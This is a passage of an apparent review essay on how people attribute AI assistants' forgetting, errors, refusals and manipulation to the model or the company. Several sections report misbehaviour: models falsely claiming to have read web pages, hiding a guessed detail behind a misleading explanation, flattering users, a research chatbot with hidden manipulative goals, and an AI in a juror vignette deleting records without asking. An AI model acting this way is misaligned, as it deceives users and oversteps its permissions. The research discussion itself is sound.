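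Forgetting often has a simple technical cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the older parts of a long conversation eventually no longer fit. Danisan gives a window of 16,000 tokens for free users of ChatGPT, 32,000 for the cheapest paid plan and 128,000 for the most expensive. Character.AI's free version reportedly allowed only about 3,000. These figures suggest that how soon an assistant forgets depends partly on the company's pricing decisions, and most of the participants used free versions. A user who concludes from this forgetting that the assistant has stopped caring has mistaken a limit of the free plan for a change in the assistant's attitude. Danisan also cites earlier research on the companion app Replika, in which some users learned to treat its limitations as personality traits.

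However, users' hurt feelings are poor evidence that they have misunderstood the cause. The people Danisan interviewed often recognized that the problem was technical but still felt personally slighted. The thesis also can't show how common such feelings are, because Danisan's recruitment message was aimed at people whose AI companion had forgotten important conversations.

### Errors

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience "nonsensical hallucinations", meaning unpredictable and meaningless replies to a request, and interviewed them about it. Participants with a computer science background or regular experience of language models saw these replies as errors, while novices saw them as the model behaving autonomously. The replies also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT,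 from soothing and polite to an unfamiliar "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to people.

The novices were probably right that the nonsense came from the model, but they were mistaken to see a purpose in it. The experienced users avoided that mistake, but calling something an error doesn't identify which part of the assistant went wrong. Someone who dismisses every strange answer as a glitch may also miss a disposition of the model.

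The three-factor theory of Epley and colleagues would predict this difference between the two groups, but the comparison is only suggestive because there were 20 participants and experience was not randomly assigned.

People may also switch between these views, as Siri users did in Guzman's interviews. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students, nearly all of whom used language models despite misgivings. They argue that users alternate between treating an assistant as a tool and as humanlike, depending on which risk they have to manage. They also cite research finding that people more readily forgive a system they see as a social actor capable of missteps. If that is right, people choose an explanation partly because it lets them keep working, so what they say after a failure is a weak guide to what they think caused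 it.

In the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, many errors have a clear cause, which often lies partly in the product and partly in the model. The chatbot could not open web pages because the product did not include web access. But when users supplied a link, the model sometimes answered as though it had read the page. In one case it summarised "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. A user who blamed a broken browsing feature would be wrong, because there was no such feature and the model itself made the false claim.

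The model's explanations could also mislead users. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset but gave only a link. The model guessed the column names, and the program crashed. The model then told the user to check that the data had loaded correctly, without mentioning that it had guessed the names. In another conversation, it refused to collect data from a website, saying that this "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". A user who believed that would have blamed the company's rules, although the chatbot could not have reached the site anyway.

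The researchers counted how often the model openly said that it could not do something. They also used IP addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users, to see who repeated an assumption in another conversation. The results for the four most common assumptions were as follows.

| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who assumed it again |
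|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Work as a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

Users who asked a text-only chatbot for a picture found out at once that it could not make one, because it can't fake a picture as easily as it can fake having read a web page. The mistaken belief may have lasted longest where the model could most convincingly fake the ability. O'Brien and colleagues give another possible reason, that people who saw the chatbot fail may have stopped using it and dropped out of the data.

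*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for that second reading. It analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. When ChatGPT stated a limitation and declined a task without attempting it, this hurt students' engagement at least as much as an outright error did. Apologies were associated with higher engagement, and predicted increased use the following week better than any kind of completed task did. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students value seeing a breakdown acknowledged and repaired. But students who bother to correct ChatGPT, and so receive apologies, may already have been more committed to it.

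An apology such as "I'm sorry, I made a mistake" also blames the assistant, whether the error came from the model, a cut-off file or a failed search. The logs do not show what the students thought had gone wrong, but the message that best predicted their return was one in which the assistant took the blame.

### Manipulation and bad behaviour

People tend to ask what went wrong when they see an error, but when an answer flatters the user or promotes a product, they are more likely to ask who wanted it that way. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed eleven short scenarios to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Each scenario included two answers to the same request, and the researchers did not tell participants in advance that one was manipulative. Thirty-one of the 34 noticed the manipulation when the assistant recommended products the user had not asked about, but only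 17 noticed it in an answer full of excessive praise. In another scenario, the assistant congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication, and one participant found this "heart-warming".

Participants disagreed about who was responsible. They named companies and developers, the model, or the user, and often said responsibility was shared or unclear. The interviewers had asked about responsibility directly and gave these answers as examples, so we cannot tell how many participants would have thought of the company unprompted.

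Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, because the researchers wrote the scenarios, adapting them from real incidents, and there was no actual model or product behind them to check. In a real assistant, an unrequested list of night lights could come from an advertising deal, a line in the system prompt or a habit the model picked up from its training data. Shi and colleagues say that companies may design such behaviour deliberately or produce it by accident, for example when training rewards answers that people perceive as helpful and the model learns to flatter. They do not ascribe intent to the model. Participants had little information about the cause, so "shared or unclear" was a sensible answer.

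Participants did not always separate error from intention either. Faced with a list of invented academic references, one said that the model was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative". The remark uses a technical term for a mistake but also gives the model a motive, so a researcher who recorded it as only an error or only an intention would lose part of its meaning.

The way an interviewer frames a question seems to affect whom people mention. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts, moving from general questions to specific ones. When Banks asked about their own use, participants talked more about what the assistant did, such as getting facts wrong or appearing where they did not want it. When Banks later asked what they thought of language models in general, half of them raised something bad, but a smaller proportion of these complaints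 concerned the AI itself, and more concerned technologists, users or wider conditions.

One participant was "constantly trying to get Copilot out of my grill" and said of the Microsoft assistant, "It feels very needy." Microsoft decides where Copilot appears in its software, so this describes a design decision as a personality trait, though the speaker may have meant it only as a figure of speech. Another participant asked an assistant how to jump-start a car and got a confident-sounding answer with the wrong directions for connecting the cables. A model wrote that answer, so it would be a mistake to blame the interface. If people generally think of the industry when they talk about AI and of the assistant when they talk about their own experience, a survey and a complaint form could give quite different pictures of whom the public blames.

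Banks also showed participants seven invented conversations, written with the help of ChatGPT 3.5, in which an AI behaves badly. In one, the AI reveals that it has been using the whole chat history to improve its own performance and profitability. In a real product the company would make that decision, but the scenario presents the data policy as the AI's betrayal by having the AI announce it in the first person. A participant who condemns the AI for it is therefore responding to the scenario as written.

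Unlike these two studies, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* used a real chatbot whose aims the researchers knew because they had written them. Over a month, 22 adults spent about 75 hours in total chatting with Day, a companion chatbot with a hidden goal for each conversation. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually showed participants Day's system prompts, the profiles it had built of them, and its goals.

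Many of the things that participants took as signs of a will before the disclosure came from how the researchers had designed Day. When Day pressed for more detail on one subject, people saw more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. When it changed the subject, with lines such as "I'm getting bored, let's switch topics", they felt it was deliberately taking over. "It has a mind of its own," one participant said. She was right that something was steering the conversation, but the researchers had set the goals, and the model generated the words to pursue them.

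After learning this, some participants felt more in control, while others experienced what the paper calls "puppet-string" disenchantment. Day's builders gave the explanation themselves, so some participants may have responded more kindly than they would have to a stranger.

The researchers knew which goals they had set, but they could not tell how much of Day's behaviour came from those goals. A model may press for detail or change the subject without being told to. To find out, they would have needed a second group who spent the month with the same model without the hidden goals.

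## Experiments on refusals, wording and trust

Experiments have the comparison group that the study of Day lacked. They keep the request or the assistant the same and change only the wording of the answer or what people hear about the assistant beforehand.

### How wording changes the rating of a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in all. Participants chose topics from a list, and the researchers supplied a neutral question and a motive to imagine. One participant asking how to make fire without matches might play a camper learning survival skills, while another might play someone who wants to burn evidence of a crime.

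GPT-4o had written five answers to each question in advance: a full answer, a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to related information, and what the researchers call partial compliance. Partial compliance gives general information but leaves out anything specific enough to act on, without disclosing the omission. Each participant saw four full answers and one of each of the four kinds of refusal. The table shows the change in the average rating, on seven-point scales, compared with a full answer.

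| Answer | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than 50% compared with a direct refusal. That figure compares how much each response raised the scores in the table above those for a full answer. Frustration was 2.30 after a full answer, 3.41 after partial compliance and 5.15 after a direct refusal. Partial compliance therefore added 1.11 points, 61% less than the 2.85 added by a direct refusal. The total frustration score was only about a third lower because it includes the 2.30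 points present after a full answer.

The imagined motive had almost no effect on most ratings. The best predictor was how well the answer matched the participant's expectations, but this is less informative than it sounds, because people who say an answer met their expectations will usually also say they are satisfied with it. The motive did affect how participants reacted to different kinds of refusal. People playing a harmless user were 0.76 points less satisfied with partial compliance than with a full answer, while people playing a harmful user were about 2 points less satisfied. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in their roles, and someone who really wants to burn evidence may react differently from someone imagining it.

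Participants weren't told which part of a product had refused, yet their satisfaction with a refusal varied by about two points depending on its wording. The same should happen when a classifier blocks a request and the user sees a message written by a developer, because the words would be the same. A company could then make its filter's refusals seem considerate or rude without changing what the filter blocks. The assistant would get the credit or the blame, at least in a survey like this one, where the questions were only about the chatbot and its responses.

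Partial compliance can make the source of a refusal harder to find, because the user may not notice that anything was refused. Participants thought it complied with their request far more than a direct refusal did. They also rated it about as transparent as a refusal that included reasons, although it concealed what was left out. A nurse who gets a vague answer about snake venom could easily conclude that the model has little information about venom.

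### Whom a refusal blames

The wording of a refusal suggests who is responsible for it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research into how people account for their behaviour. Someone who says they can't do what was asked takes the responsibility, someone who cites a rule passes it to an outside authority, and someone who calls the request wrong puts it on the person who asked.

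Li and colleagues built a taxonomy that sorts refusals by the reason they give, and then by features such as apologies and offers of other help. They applied it to the answers of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. GPT-5.5 did most of the coding, and it agreed with the human coders about the reason in 72 of 77 test cases. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% mentioned a policy, guidelines or the model's programming, and 1% said the model was unable to help. The models differed a good deal, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals and GPT-4o giving no reason in 92% of its own.

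Refusals therefore rarely mention the company. The ethical reasons they give can still be true. If training has made a model inclined not to help with violence, "this could get someone hurt" may fairly describe what it responds to. But the company chose that training, and a user who reads only the ethical reason isn't told about the choice.

"I can't help with that" is more ambiguous, since it can mean that the speaker is unable, forbidden or unwilling. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to tell users doses of a certain drug. "The company doesn't allow answers about doses of this drug" tells the user who made the rule. "I can't give you a dose" mentions only the assistant, so the user has to guess whether there is a rule at all. "I don't feel right giving you a dose" presents the rule as the assistant's own moral objection. A user who reads that last version has a reason to argue with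 the assistant or resent it, but not to complain to the company.

A refusal that gives an ethical reason can also feel like an accusation. Li and colleagues, citing Zappavigna (2026), write that moralising refusals treat the user's request as improper or unacceptable. When a filter catches a harmless question and the message gives a moral reason, the user is scolded for something they did not do, and the scolding appears to come from the assistant. The tone matters most when users are vulnerable, and around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong in some way.

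OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer. A user who finds a newer version colder may well be right that the model has changed, and would be mistaken to blame the app. It is unclear whether the companies intended the change.

Li and colleagues analysed only the models' text, so their study can't show how users react to these differences. According to Li and colleagues, users in an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024) found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than refusals that informed or redirected them. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues.

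In *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, Maeda (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot and found that emotional cues in a prompt led to more humanlike expressions in the answer. Maeda did not test users, but if the finding holds generally, a user who is already upset will see more of the language that suggests the speaker has feelings.

More humanlike design doesn't necessarily produce more trust. According to the title of a 2025 preprint cited in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), such design "increases anthropomorphism but yields divergent outcomes on engagement and trust globally". Results from one country may therefore not hold in another, and the participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* all lived in the United States.

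### Telling people what the assistant wants

Users also form beliefs about an assistant before it has written anything. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental health companion for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the agent had no motives, another that it cared about users' wellbeing, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the others to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

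Participants then rated their agreement that the agent was trustworthy on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who used GPT-3, the average was 5.13 in the group that expected a caring agent, 4.59 in the group that expected no motives, and 3.81 in the group that expected manipulation. The highest and lowest averages differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short introduction to the same chatbot.

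With ELIZA, the introductions made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that participants were only repeating what the researchers had told them, since they would then have done so with either program. But ELIZA scored about 2 for trust in every group, so there was little room for its ratings to fall.

People were less likely to believe a negative description of the AI agent than a positive one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the agent cared believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative.

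The belief may also have changed what the model wrote. When GPT-3 users thought the agent was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. A user who wrongly suspects ill will could therefore provoke colder answers and take them as confirmation. But participants didn't report what motive they had perceived until after the chat, so a conversation that went badly could instead have made them suspicious.

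GPT-3 is now very old, and the effect could be larger with today's more fluent chatbots, since the contrast with ELIZA suggests that introductions matter more when a chatbot is fluent. It could also be smaller, because many people now have years of their own experience to compare with what they are told.

### Competence, goodwill and the company

A user who trusts an assistant may trust the model to get the answer right, trust it to act in her interest, or trust the company to run the product honestly. The statement "the agent is trustworthy" does not distinguish between these.

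*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) suggests that users' belief in an agent's good faith can change separately from their view of its competence. Participants dealt with an agent that was actually manipulative, and some of them had an interface that exposed the manipulation. Of the trust measures, the interface most affected the belief that the agent was acting in good faith. Participants did not clearly see the agent as less competent.

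The GPT-3 results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The stated motive changed ratings of trustworthiness and empathy, while differences in general helpfulness were not statistically significant. But the motive also changed how effective people thought the agent's mental health advice was, which looks like a judgment of competence.

The surveys used in the GPT-3 study and by Zheng and colleagues included no questions about the company behind the chatbot. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measured trust in AI in general, which fell during the study whether or not participants had seen the manipulation exposed. The paper attributes the fall to contact with a manipulative agent, but by the final measurement the researchers had told everyone about the agent's true incentive, and that disclosure may have caused some or all of it. Either way, people trusted AI as a whole less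 because of one agent with a particular incentive.

The timing of disclosure also seems to matter. After the final disclosure, people who had already seen the manipulation exposed still rated the agent's advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than the others did. An explanation that comes only at the end may not fully undo the trust an agent has already gained.

Users may also be slow to suspect a hidden interest behind an AI. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants saw weaker ulterior motives in an AI than in a human, even when the researchers had tried to make them suspicious. A model may have no ulterior motive of its own, but the company that deploys it can have one.

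Suppose a travel assistant recommends an expensive hotel because the company that runs it used the system prompt to make it favour a partner chain. If the user believes the model chose the hotel on its merits and the room turns out to be bad, she will trust the model's competence less. If she thinks the model was trying to take advantage of her, she will trust its goodwill less. Her trust in the company may not change in either case, although the company made the decision.

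Suppose instead that there is no such instruction, and the model tends to recommend expensive hotels because of how it was trained. A user who assumes there is a paid deal will trust the company less for a motive it did not have. She may also keep trusting the model's advice on flights and restaurants, where the same tendency could lead her to overspend.

### Displays that show what the model is doing

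Someone who writes a chatbot's instructions knows more about the product than an ordinary user does, but may still predict its behaviour badly. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people from an online research panel, who were not professional designers, to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predict its traits. The participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, honest and factual, and less sycophantic, than the researchers' measurements indicated.

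Those measurements came from inside the model. For each trait, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for that trait. They then scored each participant's prompt by how far it pushed the activations along that direction. Written as a formula, the score is the projection

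s = (a · b) / ‖b‖,

where a is the activation at the end of the prompt and b is the trait's direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

The participants' errors were therefore about internal scores, and the study did not check them against what the chatbots went on to write. Some of the scores are also weak measures. When the researchers tested them on prompts that asked for different levels of a trait, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. Participants' predictions did rise and fall with the scores on all 15 traits, so they were not guessing blindly.

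Even so, the study describes a real difficulty for people who build chatbots. One participant felt the chatbot had not followed the prompt as closely as they wanted, but could not tell from the chat alone whether the instructions were poor or the model had ignored them.

About half the participants saw a chart of the scores before they started chatting. Afterwards they trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations). But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Their chatbots also ended up with traits similar to the other group's, so the chart may have made people more comfortable without changing what they built.

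A later experiment had better results. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people talk to chatbots and then rate the chatbots' traits. Seeing a chart of the chatbot's internal scores for those traits brought people's ratings closer to the scores, by 0.36 standard deviations, and a chart that changed with each message worked better than a fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, and trusted it more, although their ratings were no more accurate.

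Some of the improvement may come from reading the chart, because it displayed the same kind of score that the researchers used to grade the ratings. One participant ignored the chart, judged the chatbot by its replies and found it "very kind and empathetic", although its internal empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error. But they also describe the replies as supportive on the surface, and the score may have been wrong rather than the participant.

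*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) proposes interfaces that remind users of the people and machinery behind a model. They could present the model as a data centre, or as a fire or generator with figures for its energy use. Other designs exaggerate human features until they become uncomfortable, such as an assistant that plays a company employee and claps loudly after every message. The paper does not test these ideas on users, leaving that to future work.

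Such designs might make users less likely to forget the company, but they would not show which part of the product refused a particular request. A chart of the model's activations would not show this either if a classifier had stopped the request before it reached the model. A plain notice naming the responsible part would be more useful for this purpose and easier to test.

### Varying the source of a refusal

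Zheng and colleagues varied the wording of refusals but not their source. To separate the effects of wording and source, researchers could build a chat app around an open-weight model and have different parts of the app refuse the same harmless question. In one version they would train the model to decline the topic, in another a classifier would block it, and in a third the system prompt would forbid it. In each version, some participants would read a first-person refusal and others would read a notice that correctly names the cause.

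Participants would need to be able to try again. If they read one message and leave, they can judge it only by its wording. Over several attempts, the model may answer by chance, while the classifier should keep blocking the message.

The researchers would ask participants to explain the refusal in their own words before any question mentions a filter or a company. Participants would then give separate ratings for the model's competence, the model's goodwill and the company, and bet on whether the same message will get through next time. If their explanations depend on the refusal's wording and ignore what happened when they tried again, companies have much control over whom users blame. If the explanations change after a few attempts, users can learn something about where the refusal came from without a notice telling them.

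Another group should read a notice that attributes the refusal to a filter when the model itself declined. If these participants excuse the model and expect it to answer once the filter is removed, the notice has led them to mistake the model's own behavior for a fault in the product.

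## Experiments on who gets the blame

The people Shi and colleagues interviewed often said that responsibility for a manipulative answer was shared or unclear. In experiments on blame, participants read a short story, or vignette, in which an AI contributes to some harm. They then assign blame in numbers, either by rating each party (the AI, its user, the company and sometimes the victim) or by dividing the blame among them.

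### The path model

Much of this research uses the path model of blame, which the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In the model, a person first notices that an event has violated a norm, then asks who caused it, and then asks whether that party did so intentionally. If so, blame depends on their reasons. If not, it depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so.

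If a coding agent deletes a customer's records, someone who thinks it did so on purpose will ask why, and the answer will be about the agent. Someone who thinks it was an accident will ask who should and could have prevented it, which brings in the company that left out a confirmation step and the user who kept no backup. A person who mistakes an accident for a deliberate act may therefore never consider the company's role.

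When assigning blame, many people consider whether someone could have prevented the harm. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues asked participants to sort photographs of mushrooms with an AI app, then imagine that the app's mistake had poisoned a friend. Most participants did not think anyone had intended the poisoning, and they mainly explained their blame by pointing to what someone should or could have done. One wrote, "Developers must check their app."

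Experiments with robots suggest that appearance and behaviour also affect blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which people blamed a humanlike robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. People also gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy did not directly contribute to the task.

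### An AI with a name and hobbies

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories drawn from real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and divided up the responsibility, on average giving 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

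One of the published figures looks wrong. When Joo separates perceived experience from perceived agency, he reports that experience predicted *higher* responsibility for the company, with a coefficient of 4.09. But a paragraph earlier, he gives the same coefficient, standard error, t value and confidence interval for the AI. His table shows a negative correlation of −0.23 between perceived experience and the company's share of responsibility, and the overall coefficient for the company is also negative. The 4.09 is most likely a copying error, and people who saw more feeling in the AI gave the company less responsibility.

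The first study can't show that seeing a mind causes blame, so Joo next varied how the stories described the AI. In the second study, some of the 163 participants read about an AI that decided who at a university would get COVID-19 vaccines first. It was named Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Others read about an unnamed program. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was named Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". Participants in the second study rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7, while those in the third divided 100% among the parties, as in the first study.

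| Party | Study 2 rating, AI with personal details | Study 2 rating, plain AI | Study 3 share, AI with personal details | Study 3 share, plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.03 | 2.36 | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| Company's AI management team | not in the story | not in the story | 30.1% | 31.0% |

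The AI got more blame in all three studies, but the company got less only in the two that asked participants to divide the blame. In the other study, participants rated each party separately, and they blamed the company slightly more when the AI had a name and hobbies, though this difference was not statistically significant.

When participants must divide blame into shares that total 100%, the company's share can fall just because the AI's share rises. If a participant would rate the company 6, the programmer 6 and the AI 2, the company's share is 6 out of 14, or 43%. If the personal details then raise her rating of the AI to 4, the company's share falls to 6 out of 16, or 37.5%, even though she still rates the company 6. That drop of more than five points is nearly as large as the one in Joo's third study.

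The arithmetic does not determine whose share falls, but in both studies that measured shares, the company's fell and the programmer's did not clearly fall. Joo suggests that a company's role is more opaque than a programmer's and therefore easier to discount. That may be right, but the evidence from the third study is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. Two-sided tests would roughly double both.

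The descriptions also differed in more than the AI's hobbies. In one version Tay "determined the order", while in the other the program "was used to determine the order", which implies that somebody was using it. The description of Tony stated outright that it could make intentional decisions. Some of the extra blame may therefore come from presenting the AI as the one who decides, which a company's press release could do without giving the AI hobbies.

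### A party that cannot be at fault

Under current US tort law, which covers compensation for harm, an AI system is not a legal person. It cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay a victim, so a court has to assign responsibility to a person or a company. Because real juries can't blame the AI, their verdicts don't show how they would have divided the blame if they could. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave mock jurors the option of blaming the AI and then removed it.

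The 199 participants, all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. Each then judged two of four stories about a $100,000 loss. In one story, two businesses share a server. The victim manages it but doesn't label the files or keep backups. His neighbour gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The AI finds the server full, assumes that order records older than a week are irrelevant, and deletes them without asking.

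In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that developed and ran it). The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and participants divided all of the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 people who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. People gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 judgments of individual stories. The share was 37% to 40% for the two stories in which the company's product contributed to the harm, and 10% to 16% for the other two.

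Some of these jurors treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost records because it deleted data "without checking with anyone first", and did not separately blame the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35%, but reasoned that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

The experiment also tested the path model. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each human party and the company had caused the harm, intended it, and had the obligation and capacity to prevent it. The researchers ranked the parties by these answers. In the second round, among pairs of parties who had caused the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the same shares were assigned at random. But parties with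 identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. The path model is therefore much better at predicting who gets more blame than how much they get. Participants weren't asked these questions about the AI, so we can't tell whether those who blamed it thought it should or could have acted differently.

### Two measures of blame leakage

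Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when jurors first blame the AI and later shift that blame to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. The amount of leakage depends on where the AI's share should have gone, and they compare two answers.

Call the first-round shares V₁, D₁ and U₁ for the victim, deployer and user, and the AI's share a. The second-round shares are V₂, D₂ and U₂. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. Anything the victim and user gain is then leakage:

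L_abs = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = a − (D₂ − D₁).

The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining shares should keep their ratios and grow until they total 100. A party who started with share s should then end with 100s / (100 − a), and leakage is whatever the victim and user receive above that:

L_prop = [V₂ − 100V₁ / (100 − a)] + [U₂ − 100U₁ / (100 − a)].

Three jurors who judged a story about a leaked book manuscript all began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Dividing the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their blame would have given the victim 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%.

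| Second round | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | about 0 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B spread it over everyone in proportion, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Juror C's absolute leakage exceeds the AI's original 15 points because this juror also took 10 points off the company.

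If the law subtracts the victim's share from a $100,000 loss, the victim can recover at most $90,000 under Juror A's verdict, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's. If each defendant pays only for their own share and the user has no money, the victim also can't collect the user's share, and the sums fall to $55,000, $47,000 and $30,000.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records where the AI originally had any share of the fault, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. This measure excludes two records where the AI originally had 100% of the fault, because there were no ratios to preserve. The researchers ignored differences of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

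Each measure has some support in law. An employer generally takes on all of an employee's share of fault, which favours the absolute measure if we think of the AI as the company's employee. But when a defendant is bankrupt or immune, US courts and statutes that divide up the missing share usually do so in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to the view that the company should take everything. For the psychological question, I'd put more weight on the 27%, since Juror B only crossed out the AI and rescaled.

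Even that figure may overstate the effect of removing the AI. The experiment had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the 26 records may come from participants who would have changed their answers anyway. Participants saw their first-round answers again, so forgetting does not explain the changes.

In a third round, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with any fault. They changed their findings enough to cross the threshold in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned rules without one. Jurors who shift some blame to the wrong party are therefore unlikely to correct for it once they see how much money the victim loses.

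### Does seeing a mind lead to blame?

Joo's results seem to conflict with those of the juror study. In Joo's first study, the AI's share of responsibility correlated at 0.36 with perceived agency and 0.39 with perceived experience. In the juror study, the corresponding correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero.

The questions in the two studies were about different AIs. Joo's participants rated the AI in the story they had just read. Nguyen and colleagues asked only at the end, and told participants to forget the AIs in the stories and think about systems they used themselves, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Someone may see little mind in ChatGPT and still think the AI in a story knew what it was doing. Joo's correlations may also be somewhat inflated, because people annoyed with a particular AI could rate it higher on everything.

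The jurors' scales were also weak. Two-thirds of them gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The agency scale had a reliability of only 0.60. The usual correction for unreliability raises the correlation from 0.12 to about 0.15, so poor measurement of agency explains only a little of the gap.

The mushroom study complicates the explanation that people were rating different AIs. In their second experiment, with 501 people, Mara and colleagues asked participants about the mind of the same system they were blaming. Blame for the system was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.01), free will (0.02) or the ability to make its own decisions (0.04). Blame did correlate with calling the AI responsible for its actions (0.30), which in turn correlated with seeing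 a mind in it. Mara and colleagues conclude that mind perception is indirectly linked to blame, but with overall correlations this close to zero, the link can't matter much in a case like theirs.

The kind of harm may be a better explanation. Joo's stories included discrimination and censorship, which people could easily read as the AI's choice. The poisoned friend and the deleted records look like accidents. In the path model, blame for accidents depends on the agent's obligation and capacity to prevent them, and its inner life matters less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One experiment could do so by using both kinds of story and asking the same questions about the AI in each.

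### What the AI knew

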